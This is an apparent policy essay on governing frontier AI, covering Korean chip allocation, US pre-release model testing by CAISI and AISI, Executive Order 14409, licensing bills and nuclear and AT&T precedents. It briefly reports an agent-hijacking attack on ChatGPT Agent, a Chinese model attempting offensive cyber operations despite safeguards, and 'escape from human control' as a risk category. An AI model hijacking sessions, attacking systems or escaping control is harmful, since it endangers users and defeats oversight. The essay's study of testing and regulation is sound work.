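Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung now says that about 1,000 chips per team cannot produce a frontier model, and that companies and experts agree on the need to concentrate resources (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). The planned program would invest 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, as equity and require matching private money. A state that spreads its chips across several teams can drop one, but none of them may reach the frontier. Giving them all to one company improves the chance of a frontier model but leaves the state without a replacement, so its threat to withdraw is hard to believe.

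Money already spent makes this worse. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) quotes an industry official who said companies had committed so much to the competition that any frontier program should be linked to it "by any means." Ryu is considering some preference for the two finalists because of the expectations they have built up, although he says it must not distort the allocation of resources. Such a preference would let an old award influence the next one, though the concern for fairness is understandable. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Lee Seong-yeob, a Korea University professor who doubts that the older project is still needed, since companies and agencies would probably use a successful frontier model instead.

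Officials who have given a company a national title and a large share of the budget have their own reputations to protect. The Korean ministry picks the teams, sets the criteria in consultation with them, judges the results and answers to the public for the whole project. The third round began in September 2026, but a month later the ministry was still discussing the criteria with the three contestants, according to *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"* (이, 2026). These conditions would make favoritism hard to detect, though they don't prove that it has occurred.

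A better design would set the criteria before each round and publish every team's scores. The judges should come from a body that gets no credit for the program's success, and they should be free to pass no one. Digital Today reported that when the ministry filled the vacant place in early 2026, it reserved the right to add no team if most of the panel found that none met the criteria. Conditions on land and power should be written into the lease or connection agreement, because a president can revoke an executive order in a day. A program with only one recipient also needs penalties milder than withdrawal, such as fines or a delayed installment, because officials are more likely to use a penalty that doesn't end their own project.

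## Testing models jointly before release

Chips give a government little leverage over the richest developers, but most of those developers still let official testers examine new models before release. The company gets free testing from skilled attackers, and the government learns early what the model can do. The best-known testers are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's CAISI, which the US administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither can force a company to take part or stop it from releasing a model.

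### How a joint test works

Joint testing starts with an agreement, since developers have no general duty to show officials an unreleased model. Early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI promised the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, access to their "major new models" before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That wording does not specify which models are major or how many days the testers get. The agreements also did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI made further agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing them without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A memorandum of understanding lets CAISI and AISI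 share research and testing.

The developer can keep the weights on its own servers while testers log in remotely. With an ordinary login, they see only what a customer would see. To find out what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, they also need a version with the safeguards turned off. OpenAI gave AISI such versions in 2025, along with unpublished details of how the safeguards worked.

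The testers then choose what to look for. CAISI's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes unclassified evaluations that focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also gives this small office the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, so the office defends the same American companies whose models it tests.

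The testers send their findings to the developer, which decides what to fix. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent could take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is the company's own account, and the fix cost the company little. It would be more impressive if a developer postponed a profitable launch because of what the testers found.

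Developers often decide which test results to publish in system cards, the technical documents that accompany a new model. Transformer found that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed multiple vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. The comparison isn't conclusive, because CAISI may have found flaws that nobody disclosed, but the gap in resources is large. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Transformer also counts a share of a government loan, which brings CAISI's funding to about $15 million, roughly a sixth of AISI's.

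### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave the main role in testing to security agencies and did not mention CAISI. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, in charge. They had 60 days to build a classified set of benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA director makes that determination after consulting other officials. A model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered.

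The same three bodies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," whom the developer and the government choose together. The order links these partners to the security of critical infrastructure. A model that can find flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders, so it makes sense to let the people who run banks, hospitals and power grids use it first.

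The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public does. It also doesn't provide for what happens if the tests go badly, and it gives the government no power to demand a fix. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under a later clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

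An earlier draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House invited AI executives to a signing in May, then called it off after an overnight pressure campaign. The objectors included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of the US lead over China.

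That worry has some basis. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that Chinese models were potentially three to six months behind the leading American ones. A 90-day wait would have used up between half and all of that lead, while a 30-day wait uses between a sixth and a third. These figures overstate the lost time, because a company can keep working on its next model while officials test the last one. But Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that build such models, and the order gives no technical reason why 30 days is long enough. The Congressional Research Service lists too short a review, narrow criteria and major developers declining to take part among the order's possible gaps.

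### The framework nobody outside could read

The government began managing releases before it had a framework, as it did with GPT-5.6 in June. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a gated rollout that lasted two weeks. De Mooy reported that roughly 100 organizations had approved access in early August and found no published criteria for joining them. A bank on the list could use the new model to search its own software for flaws while its competitor waited. CAISI has the government's most experienced public testers, but according to Transformer it was only peripherally involved in delaying and then approving GPT-5.6, the most visible test case.

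The framework was due on August 1. Two days later, an official confirmed that it was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The administration did not disclose the document, the testing metrics, or when companies would start using the framework (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026).

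This secrecy favors large companies. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for publication of the framework, and Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. By then federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the framework, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework to hide corruption*. Conner has asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to American models, and the world would lose some of its best independent testing.

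Days after Trump signed the order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Gizmodo, relaying the Wall Street Journal, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials and added that CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. CAISI has still published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. In July, it also published a joint evaluation with AISI of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The ban therefore seems to exempt some assessments of Chinese models, although Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published its findings on their propaganda and censorship.

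By November the center had no permanent head. The White House had removed one director after four days in April, and his successor resigned in July. According to two former officials cited in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House would alter or mute inconvenient findings, while others hoped that a closer relationship would bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, and the public would be worse off if the center gained funding but softened its findings. The administration has also added a Super Intelligence Force (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*), but as of early November it had not explained how it would monitor compliance with September's safety accord.

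### What should stay secret

Some of the process ought to be secret. A developer that knew the exact hacking benchmark could tune a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers could study the benchmark for ideas. Testers may also find a way around a safeguard, which nobody should publish before the developer has fixed the safeguard. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who wants CAISI to resume publishing, accepts that the NSA's expertise is critical and that adversaries may try to steal American technology (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, also concedes that review before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should be classified.

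These are good reasons to hide test questions and unfixed flaws, but much weaker reasons to hide how long a review lasts or how a company can object to the result. De Mooy therefore proposes five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer.

De Mooy first asks which models should be covered, and wants developers to be able to predict the answer before they finish training. Her precedent is export control, where for decades the government published the encryption key lengths that triggered its rules but kept its assessment methods classified. The comparison is imperfect because engineers choose a key length but have to test a model to discover its hacking ability. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used in training. An earlier federal rule set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU uses 10²⁵. De Mooy admits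 that developers can stay under such a threshold or add dangerous abilities later with little extra computation. She would use it only to decide which models need closer examination, and would add checks for dangerous abilities and for changes made after training.

The NSA's double role makes this question harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research and development centers, which outside organizations run for government sponsors under special rules, do the technical assessment. These centers depend on the government for money rather than on AI developers, and the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, already has contracts with the ones proposed. They would probably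 catch technical errors but might hesitate to accuse their sponsor of favoritism.

De Mooy's second question is how long a review can last and what happens when time runs out. She wants a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it. This would prevent endless informal delays. But if testers found just before the deadline that a model could hack into power stations, and no statute clearly applied, officials would have to allow the release or stretch a law written for something else. A default to release is only safe if Congress has already given someone a clear emergency power to stop it.

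She also asks who gets early access, how a developer can challenge a decision, and what the public will learn. She wants written reasons for decisions and an appeal to a different authority. She also wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took, and what the outcomes were. None of this information would help an attacker. NIST could answer the question about access at very little cost by publishing criteria for trusted partners, as the federation proposes.

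Even a fully public framework would miss some dangers. De Mooy notes that risks increasingly come from many AI agents working together, using tools and data that the model didn't have when it was tested alone. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* cites CAISI's own research to argue that a single check in a laboratory cannot replace monitoring after release.

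### Dependence on both sides

A tester that needs the developer's permission has a reason to soften its public criticism. Suppose CAISI published a damaging report just before a major launch. The developer could deliver its next model to CAISI a week later than it otherwise would, or withhold the version without safeguards, and still comply with a loosely worded agreement. The testers would learn less, and might report their worst findings privately next time. No public evidence shows that this has happened at CAISI or AISI, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it because they rarely see what the testers asked for and did not get.

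CAISI's silence about American models contrasts with its assessments of Chinese ones. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have openly published weights, so testers can examine them without the developer's help and risk nothing by criticizing them. Washington also has political reasons to publicize the flaws of Chinese products. Both explanations fit what CAISI has published since June, and both suggest that its silence about American models is not necessarily good news.

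An agreement can reduce this dependence. It should last several years, cover every model above a stated threshold, and specify which version testers receive and how many working days they have. Testers should have the right to publish a summary without the developer's approval, once the developer has had time to fix the flaws. The same terms should apply to every company so no developer can negotiate an easier test.

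Companies also depend on the government, which has ways to punish those that decline to volunteer. In June the White House publicly urged Meta to submit its models after OpenAI, Google and others had done so (Hale (2026), in *We hope to sign the agreement soon*). De Mooy suspects that developers cooperated over the summer because they expected resisting to be worse for them. They had good reason to think so after the Fable 5 shutdown. CAISI seems to have tested that model days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision to shut it down.

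Lennett quotes two opposite complaints about the order. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans," while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntary nature a "fiction." Both can be right, because a company that needs nothing from Washington can ignore the review even if its model is dangerous, while one that depends on government favors may feel unable to refuse.

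The express denial of licensing power makes this second problem worse. An applicant refused a formal license can usually demand reasons and appeal, but a developer that "voluntarily" delays a model has no refusal to appeal, and the order gives it no enforceable rights. Anthropic could at least challenge its supply chain designations in court because Hegseth had issued them formally. To prevent informal coercion, officials should have to put every request for a delay in writing, state whether the company may decline, and name the law they would use if it declined. Each request should also expire on a fixed date.

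The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make the center harder for a president to sideline, but according to Transformer, the bill would mostly let CAISI continue its current work with more stability. Developers could still refuse to hand over a model for testing, and could still release one that had failed.

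## Licensing frontier developers

A licensing law, unlike voluntary testing, stops a developer from going ahead until it meets the state's conditions. The state can suspend the license if the developer later breaks those conditions. LawAI argues that companies need such a law too, because they get no due process when officials improvise.

### What the license covers

Congress could require a license for the company, its data centers, each training run or each release. A company license lets the regulator judge things that don't change with every model, such as security, management and the money available to pay for accidents. The regulator makes one decision every few years, and losing the license would put the company's whole business at risk, but a well-run company can still train a dangerous model.

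Data centers are the easiest licensing target to find. A large one can use as much electricity as a city, and inspectors can count its chips. But its owner may be a cloud company with many customers, and licensing the building gives regulators little information about what those customers are training.

Requiring approval for each training run could stop a dangerous model before anyone can steal or misuse it, but at that stage the regulator can only guess at what the model will be able to do. Licensing releases instead lets testers examine the finished model, but it doesn't cover what the developer does with the model before release, such as using it for months to help build a stronger one.

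The most practical design is probably to license the company and require separate approval for a few dangerous steps, including both the first heavy internal use of a much stronger model and its public release.

### From application to suspension

Lawmakers usually use size to decide who needs a license, since officials can measure size before they know anything about a model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It adds duties for "large" developers, which have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. "Very large" developers have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

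The extra duties apply only to developers that meet both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would be exempt. This is a strange gap, because such a laboratory might keep a very powerful model for its own use. The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though better training methods keep reducing the computation a given ability requires.

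Under the bill, large developers would have to register every year, which would only require filing a statement and paying a fee. Only the "independent verification organizations" that very large developers must hire would need a license. These verifiers would see unredacted records, interview staff, and report at least every six months to the department and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it will fix, and the verifier would have another week to judge whether that is enough.

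The verifiers would apply a weak standard. They would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and nobody can calculate either with much confidence. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer could justify almost any risk this way. A separate limit on risk would be harder to evade with such arguments.

Choosing who decides on licenses involves a trade-off between speed and independence. A cabinet secretary can act within a day but may be promoting the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party. These rules make the commission harder to pressure, although President Trump fired one of its members in 2025. For AI, a commission could handle ordinary license applications while a secretary kept the emergency power. The commission would also need a deadline for its decisions.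 If it missed the deadline, it should have to explain the delay in writing and face a quick court hearing, so that an understaffed office could neither approve nor block a model by doing nothing.

License conditions have to change as the technology does, but developers also need some protection from constant revisions. US nuclear law has a useful rule under which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can impose any change needed for adequate protection of the public, regardless of cost. For improvements beyond that level, it must show a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost.

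In an emergency, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The secretary would have to find an imminent risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident would also have to fall into a listed category, such as weapons assistance, unsupervised cyberattacks or escape from human control. The secretary would have to give written reasons for the order and criteria for lifting it, which would address much of LawAI's complaint.

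For lesser violations, the bill mostly relies on fines of up to $1 million a day. Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 was about $38 million a day, so a company of that size could treat a single fine as a business expense. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, which would probably worry a developer more.

### The nuclear model

Civilian nuclear power is the obvious American precedent, because private companies run most reactors under federal license. An applicant has to show that its plant is safe. An operating license lasts up to 40 years, and the owner can apply for 20-year renewals. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors can enter the control room unannounced and ask questions.

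Resident inspectors see problems that never reach a written report, but they can miss large ones. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, acid ate a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel before workers found it in 2002. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general later concluded that commission staff had let the plant delay an inspection largely to spare its owner the expense.

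The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress first passed in 1957, divides the cost of a nuclear accident. Each site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which creates a pool of about $16 billion. Liability stops there, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining damage. The pool gives every owner a reason to care about safety at other reactors, but the cap leaves the public exposed to the costs of the worst accidents.

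That shared interest also led utilities to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They understood that another accident anywhere could shut them all down. INPO sends teams of experts, many on loan from other plants, to inspect each plant about every two years. It keeps its scores from the public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare, and bad scores can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

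Resident inspectors would work well for AI if they could read training logs and internal messages. A shared liability pool could work too, though a handful of developers would have to contribute much more than reactor owners do. INPO is harder to copy. When it began, most utilities had regional monopolies, so a manager lost nothing by explaining a mistake to another utility. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, so a frank account of a failed safeguard might help a rival.

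AI models also differ from nuclear reactors in ways that make licensing harder. Engineers know a reactor's design before they build it, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities after training. A suspended reactor stays where it is, but suspending a developer's license does nothing about stolen or published weights. A licensing process that takes years would also be useless for models that developers replace every few months. The commission approved no construction of a new power reactor between 1978 and 2012, though high building costs and weak demand explain much of that gap.

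### The bills in Congress

None of the pending bills has become law. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released for comment on June 4, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, as the text for one part of that draft. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft covered companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and had CAISI certify verifiers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would certify them instead. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and Roll Call reported that this idea had already caused Trahan significant trouble.

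Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Those talks had stalled by September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. On the same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his mandatory-review bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. Senator Ted Cruz objected, which was enough to block it. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had also been pressing for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Any bill that has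 not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, outlines a law that would go further than the FRONTIER Act. It proposes risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are supposed to have access similar to an employee's.

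The plan includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build the next one, and Amodei suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases (AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026)). Because the wait applies to internal use, a license that covers only releases could not enforce it. Inspectors would need to see which models the company's own researchers were running.

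VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic. But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found little enthusiasm for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who still advises Trump, called the plan regulatory capture. He would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Under liability, officials don't have to predict which models are dangerous, and it suits ordinary harms with a clear cause. It works badly when the damage exceeds everything the company owns, which is why Congress combined nuclear liability with licensing.

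Sacks's charge depends partly on who would pay for the rules. Suppose that full compliance costs $20 million a year, enough for 40 specialists at $350,000 each and $6 million of outside testing. The table shows the burden of that fixed cost on developers of different sizes. The two middle rows use the minimum spending for each of the FRONTIER Act's tiers.

| Developer | Yearly amount | Share taken by $20 million |
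|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early 2026 | $14 billion in revenue | 0.14% |
| Smallest "very large" developer | $3.3 billion in AI spending | 0.6% |
| Smallest "large" developer | $333 million in AI spending | 6% |
| Start-up | $30 million in AI spending | 67% |

A flat rule would therefore protect incumbents, because a cost that consumed two-thirds of the start-up's budget would be negligible for Anthropic. Tiered requirements can remove most of this effect. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers only for very large developers and a yearly audit for large ones. If the audit and related paperwork cost $2 million, the smallest large developer would also spend 0.6 percent of its AI budget on compliance.

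The result then depends on where Congress sets the thresholds. In October, Sacks complained that a separate bill drafted by Anthropic would treat models trained on more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models and eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He has a point, because a model at that threshold costs about $14 million to train, assuming $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second from each chip. The start-up in the table could afford that, but not the roughly $140 million needed to train a model at the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

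The waiting period works differently because it takes up the same share of every covered developer's year. It would delay Anthropic and help any competitor the law didn't cover, including Chinese developers. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to seek this.

Anthropic's October bill gives Sacks better evidence. It would let the government block a model only above the same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, override some state laws, and allow developers to pay their own evaluators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic, which had lost a model for nineteen days to an improvised government order, would benefit from such high thresholds. But they resemble those in California law, so Anthropic did not invent them for itself. Congress can use the company's technical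 advice and still write the thresholds and exemptions itself.

### Private certifiers and self-regulation

State licensing makes one regulator responsible and gives it the power to refuse a license. But the regulator has to hire people who understand frontier models, and AI companies pay such people far more than the government does. Private certifiers can pay better and update their tests faster, but the developer chooses and pays its certifier, so it can look for a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act counters this by letting the government revoke a verifier's license if the models it approved turn out to be unsafe. The Act also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Few firms would take the work without some protection, but this protection makes the threat of losing a license very important, since lawsuits put little pressure on verifiers to be strict.

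A self-regulatory organization goes further and lets an industry write and enforce its own rules. For American stockbrokers, this is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which most firms dealing with the public must join. It examines its members and can expel them, while the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals. VandeHei and Allen (2026) say in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that the leading AI companies are now creating a national self-governing structure.

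Such a body can draw on knowledge that no government office has, but it needs a public regulator behind it. INPO had criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The plant changed only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner to change its leadership, and the top executives left within a year.

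An AI body would have a harder time disciplining its members than the stockbrokers' regulator, which oversees thousands of brokers and can expel one without damaging itself. Only six companies signed September's safety accord, and a body made up of those six would lose much of its budget and authority if it lost one of them. Its members might also write rules that burden outsiders, such as developers that publish their models' weights.

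The state should therefore keep the power to issue and suspend licenses, and use private certifiers for routine tests. An industry body would be most useful for sharing accounts of accidents and near misses, as INPO does, and it should send its full reports to the regulator. For members to also agree on when to delay their models, Congress would have to give the body a narrow antitrust exemption, because competitors normally may not coordinate their releases.

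## Regulating a developer as a protected monopoly, as with AT&T and Bell Labs

If a licensed developer delays a model to run another safety test, a rival may release one first. For much of the twentieth century, the United States removed this kind of pressure from its telephone industry by letting a private company, AT&T, run most of the network with little competition. In return, the government controlled AT&T's prices. The arrangement also funded Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor, so it appeals to people who want AI developers to be both careful and inventive.

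### The telephone bargain

Theodore Vail, who returned as AT&T's president in 1907, wanted a single national telephone system led by his company and run as a public utility. The Justice Department challenged AT&T as a growing monopoly under antitrust law. They settled in 1913 with the Kingsbury Commitment, in which AT&T agreed to sell its controlling stake in the telegraph company Western Union and to connect its long-distance lines to independent telephone companies that did not compete with it. The government dropped its challenge and left AT&T's own network intact. In 1921 Congress let AT&T buy competing telephone companies with a federal regulator's approval.

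The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to regulate interstate service, while state commissions regulated local rates. AT&T kept its monopoly, but regulators controlled its profit and expected it to work toward universal service, meaning an affordable telephone for nearly everyone. They kept local bills low partly by allowing higher charges for long-distance calls. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that by 1956 AT&T controlled 85 percent of local telephone facilities and 98 percent of long-distance ones. Its local companies bought all their equipment from its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric.

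Telephone customers also paid for Bell Labs, because its costs went into equipment prices and into fees that the local companies paid AT&T. When AT&T founded the labs in 1925, nobody knew which sciences would improve telephones, so the researchers worked on many of them. They later invented the transistor and the laser and developed information theory. The staff grew from 6,000 in 1950 to 15,000 in 1965.

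In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three companies. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs, lobbied to keep AT&T whole. The attorney general then asked AT&T to propose concessions "with no real injury" to itself. The 1956 settlement, a court order called a consent decree, largely followed AT&T's proposal. AT&T had to license its existing patents free of charge and stay out of other industries, but it kept Western Electric.

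The Justice Department sued again in 1974. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) describes how William Baxter, the official in charge, resisted Defense Department pressure to settle. In 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional companies on January 1, 1984.

### How the price formula rewards spending

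The FCC and the state commissions used rate-of-return regulation, which lets a monopoly recover its costs plus a set percentage on its approved capital. The formula is:

Allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base)

The rate base is the value of the company's approved buildings and equipment, minus past depreciation. Depreciation spreads the cost of each asset over its useful life. The allowed return pays investors for the money invested in the rate base.

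Suppose an AI developer has a rate base of $50 billion, mostly data centers and chips. Each year it spends $12 billion on salaries, electricity and other operating costs, and its equipment loses $10 billion in value. If the regulator allows a 10 percent return, the developer may collect $27 billion from its customers, including $5 billion for investors. If investors would have supplied the capital for a 7 percent return, they needed only $3.5 billion, and the other $1.5 billion is excess profit.

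Each further $10 billion of data centers adds $0.3 billion a year to that excess profit, even if the developer could have managed without them. For example, it might be able to serve the same customers on its existing chips by hiring engineers for $1.5 billion a year. A $10 billion data center that lasts five years would cost $2.7 billion in its first year ($2 billion in depreciation and $0.7 billion for capital). The engineers would cost less, but the developer earns no profit on their salaries, so it does better by building the data center. Its customers then pay $3 billion that year, twice what the engineers would have cost.

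This is the Averch–Johnson effect. In *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, Averch and Johnson (1962) showed that a monopoly under this kind of regulation behaves as if capital were cheaper than it is, because each dollar it invests also raises the profit it may keep. As a result, its production costs are higher than necessary. The effect requires an allowed return above the cost of capital but below what the monopoly would earn without regulation (Corey, 1971). If the allowed return were exactly 7 percent, the developer in the example would gain nothing from extra data centers, and below 7 percent it would put off even useful ones. Averch and Johnson also found that the monopoly may expand into other regulated markets at a loss and drive out companies with lower costs.

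Regulators rarely get the return exactly right. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, studied a large set of rate cases, the proceedings in which regulators set a utility's prices. Regulators allowed shareholders returns well above several measures of the cost of capital. These returns also rose quickly when capital became more expensive and fell slowly when it became cheaper, because companies chose when to ask for a review. A return one percentage point higher was associated with 2 to 4 percent more capital, which would be $1 billion to $2 billion for the developer in the example.

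A regulator can refuse to approve wasteful projects. The Cato Institute notes that interstate telephone companies needed permission to expand their transmission networks. Under a similar rule for AI, officials would have to judge how many chips next year's models need, mostly from evidence supplied by the company that wants to buy the chips.

### When the regulator defended the monopoly

AT&T did not let customers attach other companies' devices to its telephones. The Hush-A-Phone was a small cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing a call. It had no electrical parts, but AT&T argued that it made calls harder to understand. In 1955, seven years after the manufacturer complained, the FCC sided with AT&T. The D.C. Circuit overturned that decision in 1956, holding that subscribers may use their telephones in ways that benefit them without harming the public.

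The Carterfone connected two-way radios to the telephone network. Its user put an ordinary handset into a cradle, so no wire joined the two systems. In 1968 the FCC ruled that AT&T could not ban harmless devices like this. AT&T then required customers to rent a protective device from it if they wanted to plug in competing equipment. In the 1970s the FCC replaced this requirement with technical standards that any manufacturer could meet.

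The FCC relied on AT&T for technical evidence and on the company's long-distance revenue to keep local service cheap, so it could easily see a threat to AT&T as a threat to the telephone system. An AI monopoly could likewise argue that outside software endangers its system, and with more reason, since a badly designed program connected to a powerful model could do real damage. An independent body should therefore write the connection standards and run the tests.

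### What happened to innovation

The 1956 decree made 7,820 patents free to use, or 1.3 percent of all US patents in force. To measure the effect, Watzinger and colleagues counted how often later patents cited them. They matched 4,533 of AT&T's older patents with 70,180 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations up to 1949. Both groups were then cited at about the same rate until 1954. Between 1955 and 1960, other companies cited AT&T's patents 17 percent more than they would have without the decree. Citations from start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32 percent, compared with 6 percent for everyone else.

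The decree excluded General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse from free licensing because they already had patent agreements with AT&T, and they did not start citing its patents more. A general boom in AT&T's fields is therefore unlikely to explain the increase in citations by other companies. But the increase was small in absolute terms, at roughly 1,000 extra citations, and almost none of them came from telecommunications. A company could now use AT&T's patents to make a telephone, but AT&T's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else.

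Free patents may also matter less than technical help. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger's *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* found that use of the transistor spread much faster after 1952, when AT&T began licensing it and held symposia to teach other inventors about it, but that a later cut in royalties made no further difference.

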